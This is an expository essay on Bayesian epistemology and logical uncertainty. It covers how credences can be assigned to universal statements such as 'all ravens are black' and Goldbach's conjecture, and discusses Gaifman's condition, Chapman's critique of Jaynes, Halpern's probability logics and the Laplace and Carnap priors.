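# Logical uncertainty and the limits of Bayesian epistemology for universal statements

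## What makes a universal statement true, and what is a Bayesian's credence in it?

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief in which beliefs have degrees, called credences, from 0 for certainty that a statement is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability and change with new evidence by a fixed rule. A universal statement says that everything in some domain has some property, such as "all ravens are black". The theory has trouble with such statements because evidence is always finite, and a universal statement about an endless domain goes beyond any finite evidence. Mathematics raises another problem, because an unproved theorem already follows from accepted axioms. A person who is unsure of the theorem is therefore unsure about what follows from the axioms rather than about the state of the world. Philosophers call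 this logical uncertainty.

If an urn holds ten balls, anyone can find out whether every ball in it is black by emptying it. Nobody will ever be able to settle "All ravens are black" by inspecting every raven if "all" covers the ravens that died before anyone kept records and those that have not hatched yet. Goldbach's conjecture is about numbers. Its modern form, given in *Goldbach conjecture verification*, is that every even number larger than two is the sum of two primes. The "data" are calculations, such as 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7 = 5 + 5. Oliveira e Silva had extended the check to 4 × 10^18 by 2013, according to a web page that audits the claim *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2*. The page lists no counterexample and no accepted proof.

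### Truth in a model

Logicians write all these statements in the form "for all x, F(x)". "For all" is a quantifier, which ranges over a domain of objects, and F is a predicate (a word for a property, such as "is black"). The formula is neither true nor false until we specify what F means and which objects are in the domain. A model does both, since it consists of a domain and an interpretation of each predicate, which specifies the objects in the domain that the predicate applies to.

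Whether a universal statement covers future cases depends on the choice of domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", where "he" is a particular man and "them" are the pigeons in his loft. The domain contains today's pigeons and not the ones that will replace them tomorrow. For "all ravens are black" to cover future ravens, the domain therefore has to include them from the start.

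The Polish logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for such sentences in 1933, and he and Robert Vaught published the version for models in 1956. The truth of "for all x, F(x)" can't be defined from the truth of its part "F(x)", because a formula such as "x is black" has no truth value until x stands for a particular object. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, Tarski therefore first defined a more complicated relation, satisfaction. An assignment pairs each variable with an object, and it satisfies "for all x, G" if and only if G is satisfied whichever object is given to x, with the other variables unchanged. It follows that "for all x, F(x)", when it has no free variables, is true in a model exactly when every object in the domain is F. The same definition applies to the urn, where there are ten objects to try as x, and to Goldbach's conjecture,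 where there are infinitely many.

The clause does not refer to an observer, evidence or a proof, which makes it easy to distinguish truth from three things that people often confuse with it.

Whether a sentence is provable depends on the axioms. The completeness theorem links proof to truth for first-order languages, in which "all" ranges over objects and not over properties of objects. A sentence has a proof from given axioms if and only if it is true in every model of those axioms. A sentence can therefore be true in one model and still be unprovable, because it is false in another. For example, every ball in this urn may be black, but this cannot be proved from general axioms about urns, because those axioms also hold for urns that contain balls of other colors.

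Some universal statements can be refuted by a single counterexample. One white raven makes "all ravens are black" false, although no single black raven makes it true. Other universal statements can't be refuted this way. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that for every number n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. A counterexample would be a number with no such pairs above it, but nobody could recognise one by inspection, because "no pairs above n" is itself a claim about infinitely many numbers. Similarly, an immortal person would be a counterexample to "everyone dies some day", but nobody could identify one by observation, because living for any finite time doesn't show that a person will never die.

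Lastly, data may or may not be enough to establish whether a statement is true. Drawing every ball settles the statement about the urn, provided that one also knows when the urn is empty. For the ravens, any finite set of observations, all of black ravens, is consistent with a model in which every remaining ravens is black and with another in which an unobserved raven is white. The statement that all ravens are black is true in the first model and false in the second, so the data can leave its truth undetermined even though the facts determine it.

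### Does arithmetic have one intended model?

Each sentence of a language is, by definition, either true or false in a given model of that language. It is harder to say whether people's words pick out a model. Words about the urn plainly do. Words about ravens are open to doubt because some birds may be borderline ravens and some feathers borderline black, and some philosophers deny that there are yet any facts about which ravens will hatch. These doubts concern vagueness and time, not the word "all".

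Universal statements about numbers raise a deeper doubt, because the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, those of Peano arithmetic (PA), have more than one model. These axioms contain the basic laws of "the next number", addition and multiplication, together with induction: if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on form the standard model. To show that there is another, we can add a new name c to the language, along with infinitely many axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. A derivation of a contradiction would have finitely many lines, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finitely many of them if c names a large enough number, so no contradiction can be derived. By the completeness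 theorem, a set of axioms free of contradiction has a model. In that model all of PA holds, and c names an object greater than every ordinary number.

Logicians call such a model nonstandard or unintended. Models of PA disagree about which sentences are true. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that PA, if it is consistent, leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable, and by the completeness theorem each of these is true in some models of PA and false in others. The sceptic about arithmetic argues that the axioms mathematicians accept and the proofs they recognise are what fix the meaning of "number". Since the axioms fit many models, the sceptic concludes that nothing makes an undecided sentence true or false outright, rather than just in a particular model. Adding axioms does not help, because Gödel's result applies again to any longer consistent list that a program could print out.

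The realist answers that everyone knows which model is meant. On this view, the numbers are what one reaches from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, so c is not among them. The realist can also strengthen induction to cover every property, not only those expressible in the language of PA. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that all models of the strengthened axioms have the same structure. The sceptic replies that "finitely many" and "every property" are themselves words with unintended interpretations.

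This rejoinder is hard to refute, but it undermines the sceptic's original reason for doubt, which was that PA leaves certain sentences open. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and "PA does not prove S" is a claim about all finite strings. A sceptic who gives up a definite notion of "finite" therefore also gives up a definite notion of proof, and with it the claim that PA leaves those sentences open. There may be a stable intermediate position, but it is not easy to find.

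Goldbach's conjecture is simpler than most sentences of arithmetic because each of its instances can be checked in finitely many steps. To test whether an even number is the sum of two primes, we only need to look at smaller numbers. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) sets out the usual classification, in which sentences with a "for all" at the front and only bounded searches after it are called Π1. If PA can neither prove nor refute a Π1 sentence, the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers.

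Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture were false of the ordinary numbers. Then some even number n would not be the sum of two primes. A finite calculation could establish this by checking that n − p is not prime for any prime p up to n/2. PA is strong enough to reproduce any such calculation, so there would be a proof in PA that n is a counterexample, and hence a refutation of the conjecture. Therefore, if there is no refutation in PA, the conjecture is true of the ordinary numbers.

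The argument needs only half of the assumption, that PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture. So anyone who showed that PA leaves the conjecture undecided would also have proved it, by means that go beyond PA. The conjecture would still be false in some nonstandard model, but its counterexample there would be an object like c, larger than any number one can count to. The sceptic about the intended model can accept all of this as long as "finite calculation" has a definite meaning. The same argument is not available for the twin prime conjecture, because no finite calculation exposes a counterexample to it.

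### Credences in sentences

Probability theory in its textbook form, which A. N. Kolmogorov gave it in 1933, is about events. George Boole had suggested in the nineteenth century that one could speak instead of the propositions that the events occur, and philosophers mostly do. The rules for sentences, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives them, are few:

- Every sentence has a probability between 0 and 1, with 1 for tautologies and 0 for contradictions.
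- The probability of "not A" is 1 − p(A).
- If A and B are inconsistent with each other, then p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).
- The conditional probability of A given B is p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B), provided that p(B) is not 0.

In a language with quantifiers, the rules must use "logical truth" (a sentence true in every model) in place of "tautology". A person whose credences obey these rules is coherent. Kolmogorov's theory has one more axiom, countable additivity, for infinite collections of events: if infinitely many events can be listed one after another and no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A first-order language has no infinitely long sentences, so this axiom can't be stated directly for its sentences.

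A Bayesian's credence in "for all x, F(x)" is a credence that the world is a model in which every object in the domain is F, not an estimate of the proportion of objects that are F. Someone may be confident that 99.9 per cent of ravens are black but have almost no confidence that all of them are.

The rules of probability limit how high a Bayesian's credence in a universal statement can be. If A entails B, then A is inconsistent with "not B", so p(A) + p(not B) is the probability of a disjunction and cannot exceed 1. Since p(not B) is 1 − p(B), p(A) ≤ p(B). Nobody can coherently believe a statement more strongly than something it entails. "All ravens are black" entails that the next thousand ravens anyone sees will be black, so a Bayesian's credence that all ravens are black can be at most their credence that the next thousand will be.

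So far the rules constrain credences only at a single moment. Conditionalisation connects one moment with the next: on learning e and nothing more, a person's new credence in a hypothesis h should be the old conditional probability p(h | e). Bayes's theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, makes this easy to work out:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e)

Here p(h) is the prior, p(h | e) is the posterior, and p(e | h) is the likelihood, which measures how strongly one would expect the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

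Suppose someone gives credence 1/2 to the hypothesis that all ten balls in the earlier urn are black and 1/2 to the hypothesis that five are black and five white. She draws a ball at random, and it is black. The probability of this is 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so p(e) is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Her posterior for "all black" is 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. If she keeps drawing without putting balls back, and the first five are all black, the posterior rises to 252/253. A sixth black ball raises it to 1, because there are only five black balls under the second hypothesis.

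At that point she is certain of the colour of the four balls still in the urn. Her certainty depends on her prior as well as the draws. The prior gave no credence to urns with six, seven, eight or nine black balls, and conditionalisation can never raise a credence from 0. A white ball at any stage would have permanently reduced her credence in "all black" to 0.

The same method fails for Goldbach's conjecture. Let the evidence e be that 10 is the sum of two primes. The axioms of PA entail e, so by the entailment rule a coherent person who is certain of the axioms is already certain of e, and p(e) = 1. Conditionalising on something with probability 1 changes no credences, so checking another even number, or another 4 × 10^18 of them, does not change her credence in the conjecture.

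The rule that logical truths have probability 1 demands logical omniscience, because the axioms make no exception for logical truths that nobody has noticed. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Most people who have not looked the digit up would sensibly give the claim a probability of one in ten. Under the axioms, strictly applied, they are incoherent. Bayesians have variously accepted this conclusion, softened it and tried to escape it.

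The demand has an especially odd result for Goldbach's conjecture. If a coherent person who is certain of PA were unsure of the conjecture, everyone else would have sufficient reason to believe it. Her credence is 1 if PA proves the conjecture and 0 if PA refutes it. It can be strictly in between only if PA does neither, and in that case, by the argument above, the conjecture is true.

### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about logic

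A person is empirically uncertain when she lacks information about the world, which she could get by observation. She is logically uncertain when she has all the information she needs but has not worked out what follows from it. With unlimited computing power, she could calculate every digit of π but not the colour of a raven she has not seen. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. This is an ordinary case of logical uncertainty, because the bound had always followed from the axioms and Zhang found the derivation.

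Calculation is the remedy for logical uncertainty, but it can fall short in two different ways. A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested precision and always finishes. For credences, this means a program that takes a sentence and a number n and returns a value within 2^−n of the credence in that sentence. √2 is computable in this sense, even though its decimal expansion never ends.

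Some tasks are beyond every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for each program one might give it, whether that program will run for ever. "This program runs for ever" is itself a universal statement with checkable cases: for every number n, the program has not stopped after n steps. So no program sorts all the universal statements of Goldbach's type correctly into true and false. (The point concerns the whole family. For any one statement a correct program trivially exists, either the one that prints "true" or the one that prints "false". The trouble is to know which.)

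However, one program gets every one of them right in the end. It guesses "true", checks the cases in order, and switches permanently to "false" if it finds a counterexample. A quantity that a program approaches through successive guesses like this, with no sign of when they are close, is called limit computable. When the program runs on Goldbach's conjecture, it outputs "true" as long as it has found no counterexample, and the output never shows whether that answer is final. Credences can behave the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that revises its credences each day. Each day's credences are computable, but they converge to coherent ones only in the limit.

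The other way to fall short is to run out of time. A problem is intractable if it is computable, but the resources needed grow too fast with its size for anyone to have them. Imagine a lamp wired to 300 on-off switches, and the statement that every setting of the switches leaves the lamp lit. The domain is finite, as with the urn, so a program that tries every setting is sure to finish. But there are 2^300 settings, about 2 × 10^90, and at a billion billion settings a second the program would need vastly longer than the universe has existed. Nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth for every possible wiring, and whether one exists is the open problem of P versus NP. With 20 switches there are only about a million settings, which a laptop can try almost at once, whereas Turing's result holds however fast the computer is.

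## Can probability theory handle statements with "all" and "some"?

David Chapman, a former artificial-intelligence researcher, argues that probability theory alone cannot handle statements with "all" and "some". His essay *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on his website Meaningness, criticises the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who called probability theory "extended logic" and considered its rules the only consistent rules for any kind of inference. Chapman replies that there are several systems of logic, and that Jaynes extended one of the weakest.

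### Cox's theorem and the logic it extends

Propositional logic is the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It treats each statement as a unit that is either true or false, regardless of what the statement is about. It can represent the argument "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" only as "a and b, therefore c", which is invalid because the three letters are unrelated. Predicate logic adds names, predicates and quantifiers ("all" and "some"), so it can show that both premises mention men and that Socrates appears in both the second premise and the conclusion. It can also put one quantifier inside another, as in "for every vertebrate x there is some y such that y is the father of x".

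Chapman argues that probability theory has the same limitation as propositional logic. Its rules connect the probability of A with that of "not A" or "A or B", whatever A and B are about. Those rules alone would allow someone to be certain that Socrates is a man, give credence 0.9 to "all men are mortal" and give only 0.1 to "Socrates is mortal". Even unlimited computing power would not help, Chapman argues, because the theory cannot represent a relation between two objects.

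Jaynes drew his confidence from a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox assumed that any sane method of reasoning with degrees of belief must meet certain conditions, including that a degree of belief is a single real number, that the belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A, and that the method agrees with propositional logic wherever everything is certain. He concluded that any such method is probability theory, perhaps with the numbers on a different scale.

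The theorem has well-known weaknesses, but they matter little here, because even a flawless version would cover only propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not". According to Chapman, Cox himself was explicit about this limit, and Jaynes misread him. Chapman also reports that the theorem is false as Cox stated it, though later authors have repaired it. The proof also needs the function from belief in A to belief in "not A" to be twice differentiable, which is a strong assumption to justify by common sense. And anyone who thinks that evidence sometimes supports only a range, say from 0.3 to 0.8, will reject the assumption that a single number can represent a belief.

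Chapman is right about Cox, but it does not follow that probabilities and quantifiers can't be combined. Applying the probability axioms requires first specifying which sentences are logical truths. In this sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), probability theory presupposes classical logic. The odd credences about Socrates are coherent if "logical truth" means a truth of propositional logic, but not if it means a sentence true in every model. Under the second definition, "If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal" has probability 1, and the credence that Socrates is mortal has to be at least 0.9. The rules for "not" and "or" are the same under both definitions.

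### What Chapman's critics concede

Kevin Van Horn, a data analyst who defends Jaynes, replied to the essay in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017). He agrees that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and had thought this too obvious to mention. He says Jaynes did not know mathematical logic well and so failed to identify which logic he was extending. Van Horn thinks predicate logic belongs to a different stage of the work, in which people build mathematical descriptions of parts of the world and reason about the properties of those descriptions.

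Brian Blais concedes less in *Probability Does Extend Logic*. Chapman had complained that "P(3) = 1/6" does not specify which die is meant. Blais replies that Jaynes wrote every probability as conditional on background information. He would write "P(3 | I) = 1/6", where I includes the number of sides, how the die is rolled and anything else one knows. Blais also thinks predicate logic offers only a compact notation for what English already expresses adequately. This underrates predicate logic, because a Bayesian calculation depends on which statements entail which others, and predicate logic is the theory of those entailments when the statements contain "all" and "some".

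Chapman and Blais disagree most sharply about inference from particular cases to generalities, which Chapman places outside probability theory. Blais calls this "definitely wrong". He proposes comparing the hypothesis that every vertebrate has only one father with the hypothesis that every vertebrate has either one or two, and computing the probability of each given the data. But the first hypothesis implies the second, so no data could make the first more probable. Replacing the second with "at least one vertebrate has two fathers", which contradicts the first, makes his method ordinary Bayesian practice. Blais doesn't explain what it means to assign a probability to a sentence with quantifiers, but logicians had worked that out about fifty years earlier.

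### Putting the probabilities on models

Haim Gaifman in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss in 1966, showed how to give coherent probabilities to all the sentences of a first-order language. They spread a total weight of 1 over the models and give each sentence the combined weight of the models in which it is true.

Suppose the world contains just two ravens. There are four models: both are black, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Bacchus (2013), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, gives the weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 to the four combinations of two arbitrary propositions, and we can use the same weights here. With only two ravens, "all ravens are black" means that the first is black and the second is black. This is true only in the first model, so its probability is 0.5. "Some raven is black" means that the first is black or the second is black,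 which is true in the first three models and has probability 0.8.

Relations cause no new difficulty. Three creatures form nine ordered pairs, and a model specifies for each pair whether the first is the father of the second, so there are 2^9 = 512 models. "Everyone has at least one father" is true in 343 of them, and "everyone has exactly one father" in 27. If all models have equal weight, these sentences have probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.05. Equal weights are biologically unrealistic, since they include models in which creatures father themselves, but any other weights would also give each sentence a probability. Both sentences have one quantifier inside another, and the method uses this structure to determine which models make them true.

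In an infinite domain there are too many models for each to have a positive weight, so a measure assigns sizes to sets of models instead. The credence in a sentence is the size of the set of models in which it is true. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) extend the theory to a logic that can also quantify over properties and functions. They prove that every measure on models yields coherent credences. Conversely, if the symbols of the language can be listed, every coherent set of credences comes from exactly one countably additive measure.

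So countable additivity holds automatically at the level of models. By the compactness theorem, an infinite list of sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. Countable additivity could fail only if there were an infinite list of sentences, each entailing the ones before it, that had no model in common but whose probabilities all stayed above some fixed positive number. By compactness, some finite selection from such a list would also have no common model. The strongest sentence in that selection entails the others, so it would have no model at all, and its probability would be 0.

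### The Gaifman condition

Let t1, t2, t3 and so on be a list of all the names in the language. By the entailment rule, the credence in "for all x, F(x)" can't be higher than the credence in "F(t1) and F(t2) and … and F(tn)", however large n is. But coherence allows it to be much lower than the credence in every one of these conjunctions.

Imagine a woman who gives credence 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin settles the colour of each raven. Her credence that the first n ravens on the list are all black is 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1), which falls towards 1/2 as n grows. Her brother agrees with her about every raven on the list, but he divides the first half differently. He gives 1/4 to "all ravens are black" and 1/4 to the hypothesis that every raven on the list is black while some raven without a name is white. Both of them are coherent. Only the sister satisfies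 the Gaifman condition, which requires that

p(for all x, F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of p(F(t1) and F(t2) and … and F(tn)).

The siblings will learn differently from the same evidence. Since "all ravens are black" entails that the first n are black, its posterior after n black ravens is its prior divided by the prior probability of those n instances. Ten black ravens raise the sister's credence from 1/2 to 1024/1025. They raise her brother's from 1/4 to 512/1025, just under 1/2, and no number of further ravens will raise it above 1/2. Hutter and colleagues prove that the credence in a universal statement tends to 1 as its instances are observed exactly when its prior is above zero and the Gaifman condition holds for it. Some well-known priors, discussed in the next section, give every universal statement about an endless domain probability zero. The siblings can go from instances to a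 generality by conditionalisation, without any rule from outside probability theory.

The Gaifman condition follows if a person is certain that every object has a name. All ravens are then black in exactly the models where t1, t2 and the rest are all black, and countable additivity gives the limit. It is enough to make the slightly weaker assumption that any property the language can express has a named exception if it has any exceptions. Hutter and colleagues call models of roughly this kind "separating", and they show that credences satisfy the Gaifman condition exactly when they come from measures on separating models.

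This is a substantial assumption about the world. If we name ravens in the order in which people see them, the condition requires certainty that somebody will see a non-black raven if there is one. A language with a countable list of names cannot name every point on a line, so an exception might be at a point that has no name. The whole numbers already have the names 0, 1, 2 and so on, but meeting the condition in arithmetic means giving up some computability, as a later section explains.

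Countable additivity also has to be assumed separately if we consider only models in which every raven has a name. Take the sentences "t1 is black", "t2 is black" and so on for every name, together with "some raven is not black". Any finite selection of these sentences is true in some such model, because the non-black raven can have a name that the selection doesn't mention. No such model makes all of them true. Compactness therefore fails for these models and can't be used to derive countable additivity. Some philosophers refuse to assume it, on the ground that real experience is always finite, and they have no reason to accept the Gaifman condition either.

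### Edward's two fathers

Chapman sets a problem to show that probability theory can't get from particular cases to a generality. Researchers sequence the DNA of some monsters and find a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is the father of Edward, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. Chapman asks how this should change anyone's belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father.

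Assume that Edward is certainly a vertebrate and that the three figures rest on the same evidence. If every vertebrate has exactly one father, at least one of three things must be true: Arthur is not Edward's father, Harold is not Edward's father, or Arthur is Harold. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the probability that at least one is true is at most their sum, 0.03. By the entailment rule, the credence that every vertebrate has exactly one father is also at most 0.03.

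Patrick Suppes established the general principle in 1966. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this for propositional arguments, but the proof works for any coherent credences once "valid" has its predicate-logic meaning. If there were also a 0.02 chance that Edward is not a vertebrate, the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty would rise to 0.05.

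Coherence sets the maximum credence but does not determine the exact value. The credence can be 0.03 if the three exceptions are mutually exclusive and the universal statement is true in all of them, but it can also be 0.

Coherence also doesn't explain where the figures of 0.99 came from, and calculating them is most of the work. They are posteriors, so they already take into account how unlikely it is for an animal to have two fathers. Suppose we know that Arthur and Harold are different animals and that at least one of them is Edward's father. Before the test, the chance that both are is one in a million. The laboratory then reports a match for both. If both are fathers, it was certain to do so. If only one is, the chance of a false match for the other is one in a thousand, perhaps because someone might mix up two samples. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that Edward has two fathers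 is now only about one in a thousand. A false match is far more likely, and if Arthur and Harold were equally likely to be the father before the test, the probability that Arthur is a father is now close to 1/2.

To reach 0.99 for each animal, the probability that both are fathers would have to be 0.98. With a prior of one in a million, the test could give a false match only about once in fifty million cases. So anyone who arrives at Chapman's figures has either an extraordinarily reliable test or a prior much more open to double fatherhood. A coherent person updates all her credences together, so when she reaches 0.99 for each animal, her credence in the universal statement has already changed. This supports Blais, who said that the problem comes down to the statistical models and what each implies about the data. Van Horn is also right, because predicate logic connects a hypothesis about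 all vertebrates with a prediction about Edward.

### Probabilities inside the quantifiers

Chapman also considers sentences that themselves mention probabilities, with "the probability that" coming after a quantifier. His example, which borrows Lewis Carroll's monsters, is that for any x, the probability that x is a boojum, given that x is a snark, is 0.4. He then imagines someone who meets Edward, finds that he is both a snark and a boojum, and so gives that whole sentence a probability of 0.8. Chapman asks what the 0.8 would mean, what it would imply about the next snark, and whether the sentence would be false if the right figure were 0.400001 instead of 0.4.

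Joseph Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* distinguishes two kinds of probability statement. The first assigns probabilities to objects in the domain, as in "a randomly chosen bird flies with probability greater than 0.9". This is a statistical claim, true in some possible worlds and false in others, depending on what proportion of birds fly in them. The second assigns probabilities to the possible worlds themselves, as in "the probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9", where Tweety is a particular bird, and it expresses a degree of belief. Halpern gives each kind a precise meaning and shows how to use both in one language.

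Bacchus shows that using degrees of belief to state statistics causes problems. Suppose we express "more than 90 per cent of birds fly" as "for every x, the probability that x flies, given that x is a bird, is greater than 0.9". One bird that we firmly believe to be flightless, such as a particular ostrich, makes this false, though the statistic may well be true. If we also say that for every x, the probability that x does not fly, given that x is a penguin, is greater than 0.9, and we are certain that penguins are birds, then we can't be more than 1/9 confident that any particular creature is a penguin. We could still be almost certain that penguins exist, although Bacchus concludes that we would have to doubt it. If each of a hundred creatures had an independent 0.1 chance of being a penguin, we could be almost certain that at least one of them was.

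The same distinction resolves the snark example. If "the probability is 0.4" expresses a degree of belief about every individual snark, meeting Edward refutes it, because we now know that Edward is a boojum. If it means that 40 per cent of snarks are boojums, it makes sense to be 0.8 confident of it, because the 0.8 is a degree of belief over possible worlds, while the 0.4 is a proportion of snarks. A proportion of 0.400001 would then make the sentence false, so statisticians usually spread their credence over a range of proportions instead of assigning it all to one exact value.

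Suppose the proportion of snarks that are boojums is either 40 per cent or 80 per cent, with credence 1/2 in each, and that Edward was picked at random from a large population of snarks. Learning that Edward is a boojum lowers the credence in 40 per cent to 1/3, so the probability that the next random snark is a boojum is 1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.8, or 2/3.

These mixed sentences have clear meanings, but reasoning about them in general is extremely hard. In ordinary predicate logic, no program can decide for every sentence whether it is valid (true in every model), but a program can list all the valid sentences by generating one proof after another. Martín Abadi and Halpern proved that for Halpern's languages, no program can even produce such a list. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) gives the exact statement. A single two-place predicate,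 such as "is the father of", is enough to make such a list impossible when probabilities are over objects, and a single one-place predicate, such as "is black", is enough when they are over worlds.

In both cases the problem of recognising valid sentences is Π²₁-complete, so it is as hard as recognising which statements of the form "for every collection of sets of numbers, …" are true, which is much harder than recognising the truths of ordinary arithmetic. Allowing only countable domains and countably many worlds reduces the difficulty to that of recognising all truths about numbers and sets of numbers. Speranski and Grefenshtein show that these results still hold if the language can compare probabilities but can't add or multiply them. Banning quantifiers over real numbers makes the problem easier, but still no program can list all the valid sentences. Abadi and Halpern found one case in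 which a program can decide validity, where the probabilities are over objects and every predicate takes only one argument.

It follows, as Halpern says, that these languages have no complete set of axioms in general, although he gives complete ones for restricted cases. So Chapman is right that nobody has a general calculus for mixing probabilities and quantifiers freely, and under the standard semantics nobody ever will. He is also right that Cox's theorem didn't justify Jaynes in calling probability theory the whole of logic. But evidence about Edward can bear on a claim about all vertebrates within probability theory, contrary to what Chapman says, provided that someone has first used predicate logic to say what the claim entails and has given the claim a prior above zero.

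## What prior does a universal statement need before finite data can support it?

A person who knows nothing about the colour of ravens might try to express her ignorance with an even prior. She assumes that every raven has the same chance r of being black, whatever the colours of the others, and spreads her credence evenly over all values of r from 0 to 1. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned this way in the eighteenth century. If there are infinitely many ravens, however, this prior makes her certain that not all of them are black.

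The proof is short. If the chance is r, the first n ravens are all black with probability rⁿ. She doesn't know r, so she averages over its possible values:

p(the first n ravens are all black) = ∫₀¹ rⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1)

If an agent has a uniform prior over the chance that each raven is black, her credence that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/11 for ten ravens and 1/1001 for a thousand. "All ravens are black" entails that the first n are black, so her credence in it must be at most 1/(n + 1) for every n, and is therefore 0. Conditionalisation can't raise a credence from 0, so it stays there however many black ravens she observes.

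Her predictions about single ravens are very different. As Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, shows step by step, n black ravens turn her even spread over r into one with density (n + 1)rⁿ, which piles up near r = 1. Her credence that the next raven is black is the average of r under this new density:

p(the next raven is black, given n black ravens) = ∫₀¹ (n + 1)rⁿ⁺¹ dr = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

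After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1001/1002, or about 0.999, that the next raven is black. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1.

So she is almost sure that the next raven will be black, yet certain that some raven is not black. These credences are consistent because her credence that a run of future ravens will all be black falls toward zero as the run gets longer. After n black ravens, her credence that the next m will all be black is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When n is 1,000, that is about 0.5 for the next thousand and about 0.001 for the next million.

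Her certainty that the law is false is still suspicious, since she started by claiming to know nothing. In *Why Not Bayes*, John Norton criticises a similar argument by Peter van Inwagen. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many contain something, so spreading probability evenly over worlds gives probability 0 to there being nothing at all. Norton objects that no calculation can legitimately draw such a strong conclusion from such weak premises. Laplace's prior has the same fault. It makes her certain that there is a non-black raven because it spreads credence so smoothly that the single point r = 1 gets none.

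The zero disappears if the population is finite, though for a large one the improvement is slight. Let there be N ravens, and let someone give equal credence to each possible number of black ones, from 0 to N. Her prior that all are black is 1/(N + 1). The probability that n ravens picked at random are all black is again 1/(n + 1), so Bayes's theorem gives

p(all N are black, given n black ravens) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

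If she samples 1,000 of a million ravens and all are black, the probability that every raven is black is about 0.001. She would have to examine half of the ravens to raise it to 1/2. For an urn of ten balls, five black draws raise the probability of "all black" to 6/11. The same five draws raised it to 252/253 for the person in the earlier example, because that person's prior gave half its weight to "all black" and the other half to a single rival.

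### Carnap's continuum

Rudolf Carnap worked from the 1940s until his death in 1970 on an inductive logic, in which the evidence would fix the probability of a hypothesis much as premises fix what follows from them. He imposed a few conditions on the probabilities. Swapping the names of individuals makes no difference, one black raven raises the probability that another is black, and the prediction for a property depends only on the size of the sample and on how many of its members have the property. In Maher's presentation of the late version, these conditions lead to a formula for the next individual:

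p(the next one is F) = (s_F + λγ)/(s + λ)

Here s is the sample size, s_F is the number of individuals in the sample that are F, γ is the probability of F before any evidence, and λ is a positive number that determines how slowly the evidence outweighs γ. The effect is the same as having made λ imaginary observations before the real ones. With γ = 1/4 and λ = 2, a sample with one F among three individuals gives a probability of (1 + 0.5)/5, or 3/10. Each value of λ gives one method in what Carnap called a continuum of inductive methods. Laplace's rule is the case with γ = 1/2 and λ = 2. Carnap thought that λ should be 1 or 2, and Maher argues for 2.

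Every positive λ gives the law probability 0. After n black ravens in a row, Carnap's believer assigns a probability of λ(1 − γ)/(n + λ) to the next one not being black, which is her doubt at that point. Her prior for an endless run of black ravens is the product of all the factors (1 − doubt), and this stays above zero only if the doubts have a finite sum. Under Laplace's rule the doubts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Other positive values of λ change the size of the doubts, but they still shrink roughly as 1/n, so their sum also grows without limit. Setting λ to 0 would avoid the problem, but the believer would then, absurdly, be certain after one black raven that all the others are black.

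Carnap knew that his inductive logic gave universal laws zero probability in an infinite domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he replied by explaining the confirmation of a law in terms of the confirmation of its next unobserved instance. An engineer building a bridge needs to believe only that the steel in that bridge will behave in a certain way, not that all steel everywhere will, and a probability like 0.999 may be good enough for that.

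The probability of the next instance is a reasonable account of what engineers need, but it doesn't measure credence in the law. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 observed ravens are black and one is white. The white raven refutes the law that all ravens are black, yet Laplace's rule still gives a probability of 1000/1002 that the next raven is black, barely less than the 1001/1002 it would give if all 1,000 had been black. Maher doubts that it is a defect for Carnap's system to give universal laws zero probability in an infinite domain, and he points out that the system can be modified in several ways to avoid this.

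### Popper's argument and Howson's reply

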